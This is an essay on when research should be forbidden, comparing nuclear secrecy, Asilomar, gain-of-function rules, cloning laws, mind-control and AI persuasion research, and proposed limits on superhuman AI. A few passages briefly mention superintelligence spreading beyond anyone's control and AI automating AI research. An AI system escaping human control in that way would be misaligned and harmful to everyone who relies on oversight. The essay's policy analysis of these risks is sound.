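Secrecy has at most slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists to design a bomb from published material, and they produced a credible design. The main obstacle to building a bomb is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which requires large plants that inspectors and satellites can often find. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many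 people feared in the 1960s, and control of these materials probably explains this more than secrecy does. Secrecy also keeps outside scientists from checking official claims about weapons.

Biologists restricted their own research in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes between species. Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected, and in July 1974 he and other prominent scientists asked all researchers to hold off on the riskiest kinds of gene transfer. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to keep a few experiments off limits and resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

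The halt lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, because the experiments had done no detectable harm. The rules were broken at least once, when scientists in San Francisco trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before officials had certified it. The journal *Science* reported the breach in 1977. Asilomar did patients little harm, since bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978.

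Asilomar worked in favourable conditions. The field was small, the scientists knew one another, and most depended on public grants. They could also test the danger in small, contained steps. The participants set aside harder subjects, including biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes.

### Findings that might do harm

Some philosophers would restrict research because of how people might act if they believed its results. The usual example is the search for inborn differences in intelligence between races or sexes. *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research* (Silk, 2019) describes the arguments of Janet Kourany and Philip Kitcher. Kourany thinks scientists should look first for social causes of a difference between groups, such as poverty or racism, and consider biological ones only if those explanations fail. Otherwise, she argues, a stereotype gains scientific respectability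 during the years researchers take to disprove it.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher considers research into inborn differences between groups. If the research finds no difference, people who already believed in equality learn little, and many who did not will ignore the result. If a flawed study seems to find one, many people will accept it on weak evidence because it suits an existing prejudice, and support for members of the disadvantaged group may fall. Kitcher concludes that where people react this way, scientists have a duty not to do the research, because its effects are likely to be bad even when they mean well.

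He still opposes a legal ban because prejudiced people would conclude that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and researchers who defied the ban could pose as "the gallant heirs of Galileo". Silk adds that the exact limits of such a ban would be hard to set, even for publicly funded science.

The psychologist James Flynn objected to this restraint. He spent years arguing against Arthur Jensen's claim that the gap between Black and white Americans' test scores was largely genetic, and found that average scores had risen over a few generations, far too fast for genes to explain. Flynn argued that if everyone had avoided the subject, Jensen's claim would have stood without a good reply. His work is strong evidence that the research can correct prejudice, though it does not show that corrections reach as many people as the original claims. Restraint in this field comes mainly from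 funders, journals and scientists' own choices, and it is hard to observe because a quiet decision not to study a question, unlike a published conclusion, leaves no record.

### Which comparisons hold

| Limit | Harm feared | What marks the forbidden act | How breaches come out | Benefit given up | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Unhealthy children, lost dignity | Implanting a cloned embryo | A birth, then a DNA test | Little | Yes, with help from technical difficulty |
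| Heritable editing | Inherited errors, designer babies | Implanting an edited embryo | Trial records, colleagues, a birth | Healthy children for a few couples | One known breach |
| 14-day limit | Using embryos as material | A number of days, or the streak | Licences and records | Knowledge of early development | Yes, but support is weakening |
| Biological weapons | Epidemics | Hostile purpose | Defectors, accidents | Little | Broken on a vast scale |
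| Chemical weapons | Mass poisoning | Hostile purpose | Inspections, samples | Little | Mostly |
| Dangerous pathogens | A pandemic | Expected or actual result | Grant reviews, publications | Disputed | Loosened and tightened repeatedly |
| Mirror life | Unstoppable infection | A living mirror cell | Colleagues, purchases | Little | Untested |
| Nuclear secrets | More states with the bomb | Communicating the information | Publication, counter-espionage | Open debate | Partly |
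| Asilomar | Escaped microbes | Experiments above a risk level | Colleagues, funders | A short delay | Yes, until scientists relaxed it |
| Group differences | Stronger prejudice | The question asked | Publication | Correction of errors | No formal ban |
| Mind-control research | Lost control over one's own mind | Disputed | Rarely, if the method is covert | Treatments, defences | No general ban |
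| Superhuman AI | Extinction, loss of power | Training compute, as a proxy | Inspection of chips and data centres | Possibly enormous | No binding ban |

Heritable editing is a good comparison for brain implants. A surgeon needs a clinic, a patient and equipment, as He Jiankui did, so a government can allow laboratory work and punish anyone who puts a forbidden device into a person. The comparison fails for covert persuasion, because He's experiment produced children whose existence was bound to raise questions, whereas a persuaded voter may notice nothing.

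The general-purpose criterion also carries over in part. The design of a sedative spray for use on crowds, or of a headset with a hidden setting that weakened resistance, would be evidence of the company's purpose. Software gives an inspector less evidence, because the same model can persuade someone to sign a petition or explain her pension, and one copy can serve ten conversations or a million. The developer's records might show the purpose better, for instance if engineers had trained the model to choose whichever reply changed the most minds. But Hackenburg and colleagues did this to measure the danger, so the same records would also be consistent with honest research.

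Research on group differences is a poor model for mind-control research, because a method of manipulation harms people when someone uses it, whether or not the public believes it works. It is a better model for experiments that might weaken people's belief in free will. Kitcher's warning about bans applies to both. After MKUltra, a law against studying mind control could easily persuade people that the government already had a working method and wanted to stop others from developing one.

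Superhuman AI and nuclear weapons both need scarce materials and large sites. But the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold every year, so controls on chips would need constant tightening. Nuclear controls have mostly not needed this, because the amount of uranium in a bomb does not fall that quickly.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent for limiting AI research than Bill Joy hoped. The convention can leave research free because a scientist can study a germ for years without building a weapon, whereas training a large AI model both builds and tests it. The Soviet weapons programme, which continued after the country joined the convention, is a reason to distrust any such treaty without inspectors. AI companies could still copy parts of the 1975 Asilomar guidelines on genetic engineering, such as matching precautions to risk. However,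 these companies do not depend on public grants, and testing a weak model in a sealed computer may reveal little about how a much stronger one would behave.

Of these fields, mirror life poses the danger most like that of superintelligence. Both could spread beyond anyone's control, and neither exists, so a limit has to come before there is proof of danger. However, neither the steps towards a mirror bacterium nor reproductive cloning makes money on the scale that AI models do. A country that bans cloning also gives its rivals no advantage, while a country that gave up superintelligence on its own would have to worry about who else might build it.

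## Tests for deciding which research to forbid

Existing limits define the forbidden act in different ways. The weapons treaties define it by purpose, the cloning laws by one step in the clinic, and the American order on dangerous pathogens by what the work is likely to produce. A legislature that wanted to restrict research on manipulation or superhuman AI could forbid a project because of the researcher's purpose, the means used on participants, the capability the work would create, the damage that misuse could do, or some combination of these. It could also send a list of topics to expert reviewers and leave the decision to them. These tests require different evidence and lead to opposite decisions on some projects.

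### The researcher's purpose

An inspector judging a project's purpose needs its grant applications, design documents, internal messages and the name of its funder. Sometimes these are enough. MKUltra would have failed a purpose test based on its own records if anyone outside the CIA had been able to read them.

The test fails when well-meaning people make something dangerous. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make pest mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, points out that scientists often have different intentions from the people who use their work, and assumes that someone will always try to exploit whatever is technically possible. One of his examples is research that infers personality from people's online activity. The political consultancy Cambridge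 Analytica later used related methods, and Hagendorff thinks that keeping the research private might have prevented much harm to elections. That is doubtful, because personal tailoring added very little to persuasion in the large British experiments. But the consultants certainly had a different purpose from the scientists.

A purpose test can also block legitimate researchers, since a team that studies manipulation may keep records that resemble a manipulator's. People disagree, too, about which purposes are bad. If a health ministry trained an AI to talk parents into vaccinating their children, some of the parents would see it as control, even though the ministry would probably consider it care.

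### The means used on participants

Both sides of a Chinese debate accepted limits on technology but disagreed about whether to limit basic science, which seeks only knowledge. In *Does Science Really Have No Restricted Areas?*, Han Yuehong argues that basic science does have forbidden zones, mainly because of its means. Nazi doctors used nearly 300 prisoners in about 400 freezing experiments, and 80 to 90 of them died directly from the cold. Han thinks that knowing how the body responds to cold is worthwhile, but that the doctors were wrong to torture and kill people to learn it. The surgeon Robert Berger concluded in 1990 that the Dachau records of these experiments were too unreliable to use, but Han's argument would hold even if they had been excellent.

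Han rejects possible misuse as a reason to stay ignorant. When scientists mapped the human genome, people could foresee that insurers and employers might discriminate against anyone with unlucky genes, and that someone might try to design genetic weapons. Han would still have allowed the mapping, and would intervene only when somebody turned the knowledge into a technology, judging the technology by both its ends and its means. On this view, nobody should regret that Einstein was free to study mass and energy, even if they think the United States should have given up building the bomb.

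The evidence for a means test is the easiest to get, because a committee can read the protocol and the consent form before the first volunteer arrives. The committee also has to weigh the risk, because consent does not justify every experiment. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely told New Humanist in 2022 that scientists should not do things to people without consent or take risks out of all proportion to the benefit. He defended surgeons who had given a dying man, David Bennett, a heart from a genetically modified pig. Bennett died weeks later, but he was a competent adult whose chances without the transplant were even worse.

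However, a committee that looks only at participants ignores everyone outside the laboratory. People who are later manipulated using the research never consented to it, and an AI project may have no participants at all. Han would protect outsiders once the knowledge becomes a technology, but this is too late if the experiment itself produces the dangerous system. To avoid this problem, Han would have to classify training a powerful AI model as technology from the start.

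In *Research on Artificial Intelligence Risk*, Wang Yanyu (2020) argues that the belief that science has no forbidden zones is itself dangerous, because AI researchers keep trying to make systems more autonomous and better at improving themselves. Wang doubts that conscience will restrain them. The computer scientist Joseph Redmon gave up computer vision research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy, but Wang expects few others to do the same. Wang therefore wants to ban whole directions of AI research and penalize those who pursue them. Officials would have to judge what the research is likely to create, and Wang concedes that people often cannot tell whether a new AI technique will do harm.

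### The capability the work would create

Under a capability test, a regulator asks what someone could do with the results that nobody could do before, whatever the researchers intended. The regulator has to forecast this, because permission comes before the experiment. American reviewers have made such forecasts about microbes since 2012, deciding whether an experiment can reasonably be expected to have any of seven effects, such as making a microbe more harmful or helping it resist treatment.

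In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) checked whether experts agree about these effects. Three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, reviewed 22 virus studies under the American criteria. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, and they split on the other seven. Three people tossing coins would have agreed on only five or six of the 22, so the criteria do guide judgment. But the real disagreement is probably greater than these figures suggest, because one specialist wrote an assessment of each study and the others then said whether they agreed with it. The published table also seems to list one study twice, once as unanimous and once as a split.

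Reading finished papers gave the specialists another advantage over a regulator. In one of the disputed studies, scientists replaced a gene in the vaccinia virus with a monkeypox gene that they seem to have expected to suppress the immune response, but it didn't. A reviewer who saw only proposals might have banned this harmless experiment and approved the dangerous mousepox project.

The test can also penalise precautions. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis grows slowly, and scientists must handle it in high-security laboratories. Many therefore move one of its genes into a harmless relative, which forms colonies in three days instead of three weeks, and study the gene there. Godbold and colleagues consider most such gene transfers dangerous under the official criteria, because the harmless bacterium gains a harmful function. Yet the modified bacterium may be much safer to work with than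 the one that causes tuberculosis.

### How much harm misuse could do

A severity test concerns how bad misuse would be and whether anyone could undo the harm. Hagendorff suggests asking how many people the harm would affect, how soon it could happen, and how much skill and equipment a wrongdoer would need. He also considers whether the harm would be permanent, whether investigators could trace it, and whether victims could get redress. By these measures, covert AI persuasion is more worrying than electrodes, because its victims may never notice it.

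The regulator would need estimates of how likely the misuse is and how much harm it would do. The US government received a formal analysis of risks and benefits during its first pause in funding for dangerous virus research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also commissioned an ethics paper, *Gain-of-Function Research*, on how to weigh them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that one group of scientists wanted a quantitative assessment before anyone created more potential pandemic viruses. Another group replied that the risks and benefits are hard to assess accurately because such research often has unexpected results. The second group was probably right, but a regulator who cannot estimate the benefits has no more reason to approve the work than to refuse it.

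Judgments of severity can be too high or too low. A critic can imagine a catastrophic use for almost any discovery, and a new danger has no track record to show how serious it is. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation cheaply. It released smaller versions in stages and the full one in November, after finding "minimal evidence of misuse". Hagendorff doubts that the company's monitoring could have detected secret misuse. By November other organisations were offering similar tools online, so withholding GPT-2 had done little to keep such tools from the public.

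Researchers often excuse their work by saying that if they refuse to do it, someone else will. Hagendorff replies that a refusal may lead others to refuse, citing studies in which good behaviour spread from one person to another. One of these studies concerned neighbours buying solar panels, which is weak evidence about rival laboratories. His second reply is stronger, that nobody else is certain to make the discovery, so a researcher can truthfully say only that someone else might.

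A little algebra takes this further. Let *B* be the benefit of a project, *H* the harm if someone misuses it, *q* the chance of misuse, and *s* the chance that another team would get the same result anyway. Going ahead changes the expected outcome by

(1 − *s*)(*B* − *qH*).

If the expected harm *qH* is greater than the benefit, this is negative for every *s* below 1. Suppose the benefit is worth 10 units and there is a 2% chance of misuse that does 1,000 units of harm. The project then makes things worse by 10 units on average. If another team is 90% likely to do the work anyway, going ahead still makes things worse, but by only one unit on average.

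The excuse is stronger if the other team would be more careless and going first would stop that team. With a 5% chance of misuse, the rival's version would be worse by 40 units, so a careful team might do good by going first. AI companies often argue this way. But the argument fails if the rival continues after losing the race, or if the careful team's results help it catch up.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines when the US government may stop people in advance from communicating research. Under the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and no clear precedent treats a speculative risk as enough, even a risk of human extinction. Because this standard protects speech, a government could more easily limit the training of a dangerous model than an article about how to train one.

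### A list of topics for expert review

With a review list such as China's, the legislature names the topics and experts decide whether to allow each project. Researchers only need to know whether their topic is on the list, but the experts still face the same problems of purpose, capability and severity.

Lists quickly go out of date. In February 2013, American health officials issued special rules for research that made H5N1 bird flu more contagious. Within weeks, people in China were dying of a different bird flu, H7N9, and in August the officials extended the rules to cover it. A list can also miss most dangerous experiments. The American policy of 2012 covered 15 microbes and toxins. Godbold and colleagues searched for papers that used the phrase "gain of function" and found 15 dangerous experiments, none of which involved a bacterium or virus on that list. In 2024, officials planned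 to expand the list to more than 100 microbes and toxins. The 2025 order replaced the expanded list with a definition that covers any pathogen or toxin.

Reviewers also need rules for rejecting research. According to Epstein, the most important rule of 2013 let scientists make a more dangerous virus only if nature might produce it too. Otherwise the laboratory would be the most likely source of the disease the research was meant to prevent. A similar rule for persuasion research would let scientists test methods that advertisers or propagandists are likely to try anyway, but not invent a powerful new method just to see whether people could resist it. Reviewers would have to guess what propagandists are likely to try, but there is more evidence about propagandists' habits than about how viruses will mutate.

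### Five projects

To compare the tests, suppose that each takes a simple form:

- **Purpose:** forbid research that aims to control people without their agreement, or to build AI that surpasses them at most thinking.
- **Means:** forbid research without valid consent, or with unreasonable risk to participants.
- **Capability:** forbid research likely to produce a new tool for changing what people feel or choose, or AI that surpasses them at most thinking.
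- **Severity:** forbid research whose misuse could do serious and lasting harm to a great many people.
- **Review list:** send a project to outside experts if it falls under one of the four topics on China's list that concern minds or decisions.

| Project | Purpose | Means | Capability | Severity | Review list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adaptive brain implant for depression | Allow | Allow, with safeguards | Forbid | Allow | Review |
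| A consented trial of AI persuasion on voters | Depends on the sponsor | Allow | Forbid if it trains a better persuader | Unclear | Review |
| A BCI that sharpens healthy pilots' attention | Allow | Allow if they can freely refuse | Unclear | Allow | Probably review |
| A superhuman theorem prover | Allow | Allow | Allow | Probably allow | No review |
| An AI trained to automate AI research | Unclear | Allow | Forbid if later systems count | Forbid | Probably no review |

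The adaptive implant helps a patient because it changes how she feels without her deciding anything at that moment. The capability test would therefore prohibit a treatment that may be her best hope. A legislature could permit the treatment by adding "without the person's consent" to the rule. But nobody can tell from a device whether the people who use it will ask for consent, so the rule would then regulate use rather than capability.

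Whether to forbid the trial on voters depends more on its details than on its topic. A university that tests an existing model gives propagandists little they don't already have, whereas a campaign firm that trains a model on the replies that win votes creates a new tool. The voters' consent also doesn't cover other people affected by the election. If the AI changed the votes of 5% of 2,000 participants, those 100 votes could decide a close local election. The researchers could run the trial after polling day or use invented candidates, though the results would be less realistic. The severity of the harm is hard to judge because a change of opinion may fade within months, while a government elected because of it stays in office for years.

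The pilots' device mainly raises a problem of consent. An airline that paid for the research could ground a pilot who refused to take part, so her signature on a consent form would be weak evidence that she agreed freely. Researchers could recruit pilots independently of the airline, keep the results from their employers and test the device in a simulator. It is unclear how the capability test applies, because a legislature might or might not count attention as part of what people choose.

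A superhuman theorem prover surpasses people in only one field, and separate software can check each step of a formal proof, so mathematicians don't need to trust the prover. If the capability rule were worded "any thinking" instead of "most thinking", it would ban the prover and, on a literal reading, pocket calculators too. The prover still carries some risk, because it might find a mathematical weakness in the encryption that protects bank accounts, and its training methods might help someone build a more general system.

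A project to build an AI that automates AI research has no participants to protect. Its developers could truthfully say that they want to speed up medicine, although the immediate result would be more capable AI. The project would also weaken other restrictions. Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", and this project probably would. Officials would still have to decide whether to monitor or stop it. China's list might miss the project, because the list was evidently written with public opinion, health and safety in mind, and a program that improves other programs need not directly affect any of them.

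The tests disagree partly because they protect different people. Nearly everyone the implant could harm is a patient in the trial, so a means test that examines risk strictly covers most of the possible harm. The automated AI researcher could harm only people outside the laboratory, so passing the means test gives no reason to think it is safe. A regulator who counted the five verdicts as votes would miss this difference. It makes more sense to ask first who could be hurt, and then to choose a test that covers them.

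The purpose and capability tests also disagree because the same experiment can both measure a danger and create it. The persuasion trial does more to create the danger if anyone trains a new model, and otherwise does more to measure it. A condition on the trial, such as a ban on training the persuader further, could separate measuring the danger from creating it better than a ban on the topic could.

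### Vague boundaries

Some critics think nobody could write a workable research ban. The biologist David Baltimore argued in 1978 that it would be impossible to devise controls that cut off only one area of fundamental research. Early attempts to ban human cloning partly support his view. After Dolly's birth, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills, which contained at least 14 definitions of cloning. Some bills prohibited creating genetically identical individuals, which on a literal reading would have made it a crime to have identical twins. Others prohibited cloning any cell or molecule, which would have covered most of modern genetics. In 2004 a Californian county restricted genetically modified crops with a law that wrongly defined DNA as a protein.

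These were mistakes, and better-informed drafters could have avoided many of them. Most later cloning laws work quite well because they forbid implanting a cloned embryo. But even a clear law may stop making sense as science changes, and that problem is harder to solve. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Scientists later found that about half of all chemicals may cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and courts would not let officials ignore trivial risks. Congress did not change the law until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues.

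When a boundary is vague, legislatures often use a measurable threshold in its place. Dusk has no exact end, but a traffic law can require headlights from half an hour after sunset. Some drivers will switch them on too early and others too late, but this does little harm. Embryo research has a 14-day limit, and the proposed limits on AI use training compute. A ban can therefore work despite a vague boundary if the threshold tracks the real concern closely enough and the mistakes are tolerable. Mistakes are less tolerable when the penalty is prison, and training compute is becoming a less accurate measure of danger each year.

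Good proxies are hard to find for research on influencing minds. An inspector can measure the current in an electrode, but more current does not reliably mean more control. The shift in people's opinions is closer to the real concern, but researchers can measure it only by running the experiment. A legislature could instead cap how many people a team may test a persuasive system on. A cap would be easy to check and would limit the immediate harm, but a cap of 10,000 would have prevented the largest study of AI persuasion, which needed almost 77,000 participants to compare many models and methods.

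A ban with vague boundaries can still stop the clearest cases. Nobody needs an exact definition of manipulation to see that secretly drugging a colleague is wrong. Vagueness is a serious objection mainly when many ordinary projects fall near the boundary, because their researchers cannot tell whether their work is allowed.

### When a ban spreads

Heather Douglas, a philosopher at Michigan State University, told New Humanist that research bans have to be explicit, well known and open to debate, and "they can't be mushy". Her example is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, to use its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The agency behaved as if Congress had banned research on gun violence, and Congress did not clarify the law until 2018. Congress had also cut the agency's budget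 by the amount it had been spending on gun research, so officials had reason beyond the law's wording to think Congress wanted the research stopped.

The May 2025 order against dangerous pathogen research had similar effects within weeks. NIH (2025) told scientists it would not accept requests for exceptions for work that met the order's definition. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed the ones they thought harmless. According to the agency's statement, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, a senior official ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Many were for research on how the bacterium interacts with the immune system, which scientists need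 to understand to find new drugs and vaccines. Some may have deserved a closer look, since officials had flagged twelve under the category that includes resistance to treatment. But officials who might get into trouble for missing a dangerous project, and not for stopping a useful one, have a strong incentive to flag too many.

A popular label is a poor basis for deciding which research to forbid. Godbold and colleagues found 20,099 papers that mention "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Nearly three-quarters were about human genes and mentioned no microbe, and only 15 described dangerous experiments that met the official criteria. They also found 62 papers in which scientists had given a microbe a harmful function from another species, but only 12 of these used the phrase. A ban on "gain-of-function research" would therefore cover thousands of harmless studies and still miss most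 of the dangerous ones. "Mind control" and "superintelligence research" could easily become labels of the same kind, because few scientists would describe their own work that way.

Bans can also stop people from preparing defences. *Virology under the Microscope*, written by virologists in support of their field, accepts that the risks of some experiments outweigh the benefits, but argues that even research of concern can help with vaccines and pandemic preparation. Although the virologists have an interest in making this argument, it applies at least as well to persuasive AI, because nobody can find out whether a warning protects people from a persuasive system without exposing them to such a system. An exemption for protective research would help, but officials would have to judge who was really building a defence, which would raise all the difficulties of the purpose test again.

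The obvious remedy is a narrow ban, but experts on AI disagree about what it should cover. Hagendorff thinks it a mistake to restrict basic research in machine learning, because its methods serve many purposes. He would consider limits only on specific applied work, such as software that fakes videos, and worries that even these would damage scientific freedom. Barnett would instead restrict research that makes AI more capable in general and leave specific applications alone as far as possible. The two are trying to prevent different harms. Hagendorff, writing in 2019, was concerned with people misusing existing tools and found much of the discussion of general AI far-fetched. Barnett is concerned with systems that could cause a catastrophe because they are so generally capable.

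A rule combining the two approaches would cover both specific tools and general methods, so it would hardly be narrow. A legislature worried about manipulation could follow Hagendorff and restrict a few applications without affecting the theorem prover or most AI research. That approach would not work for a legislature worried about superintelligence, because the research it fears also improves much ordinary software. Its inspectors would also have to watch law-abiding scientists most closely. Scher classes researchers as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles prohibited work, but does not define the boundary between the two.
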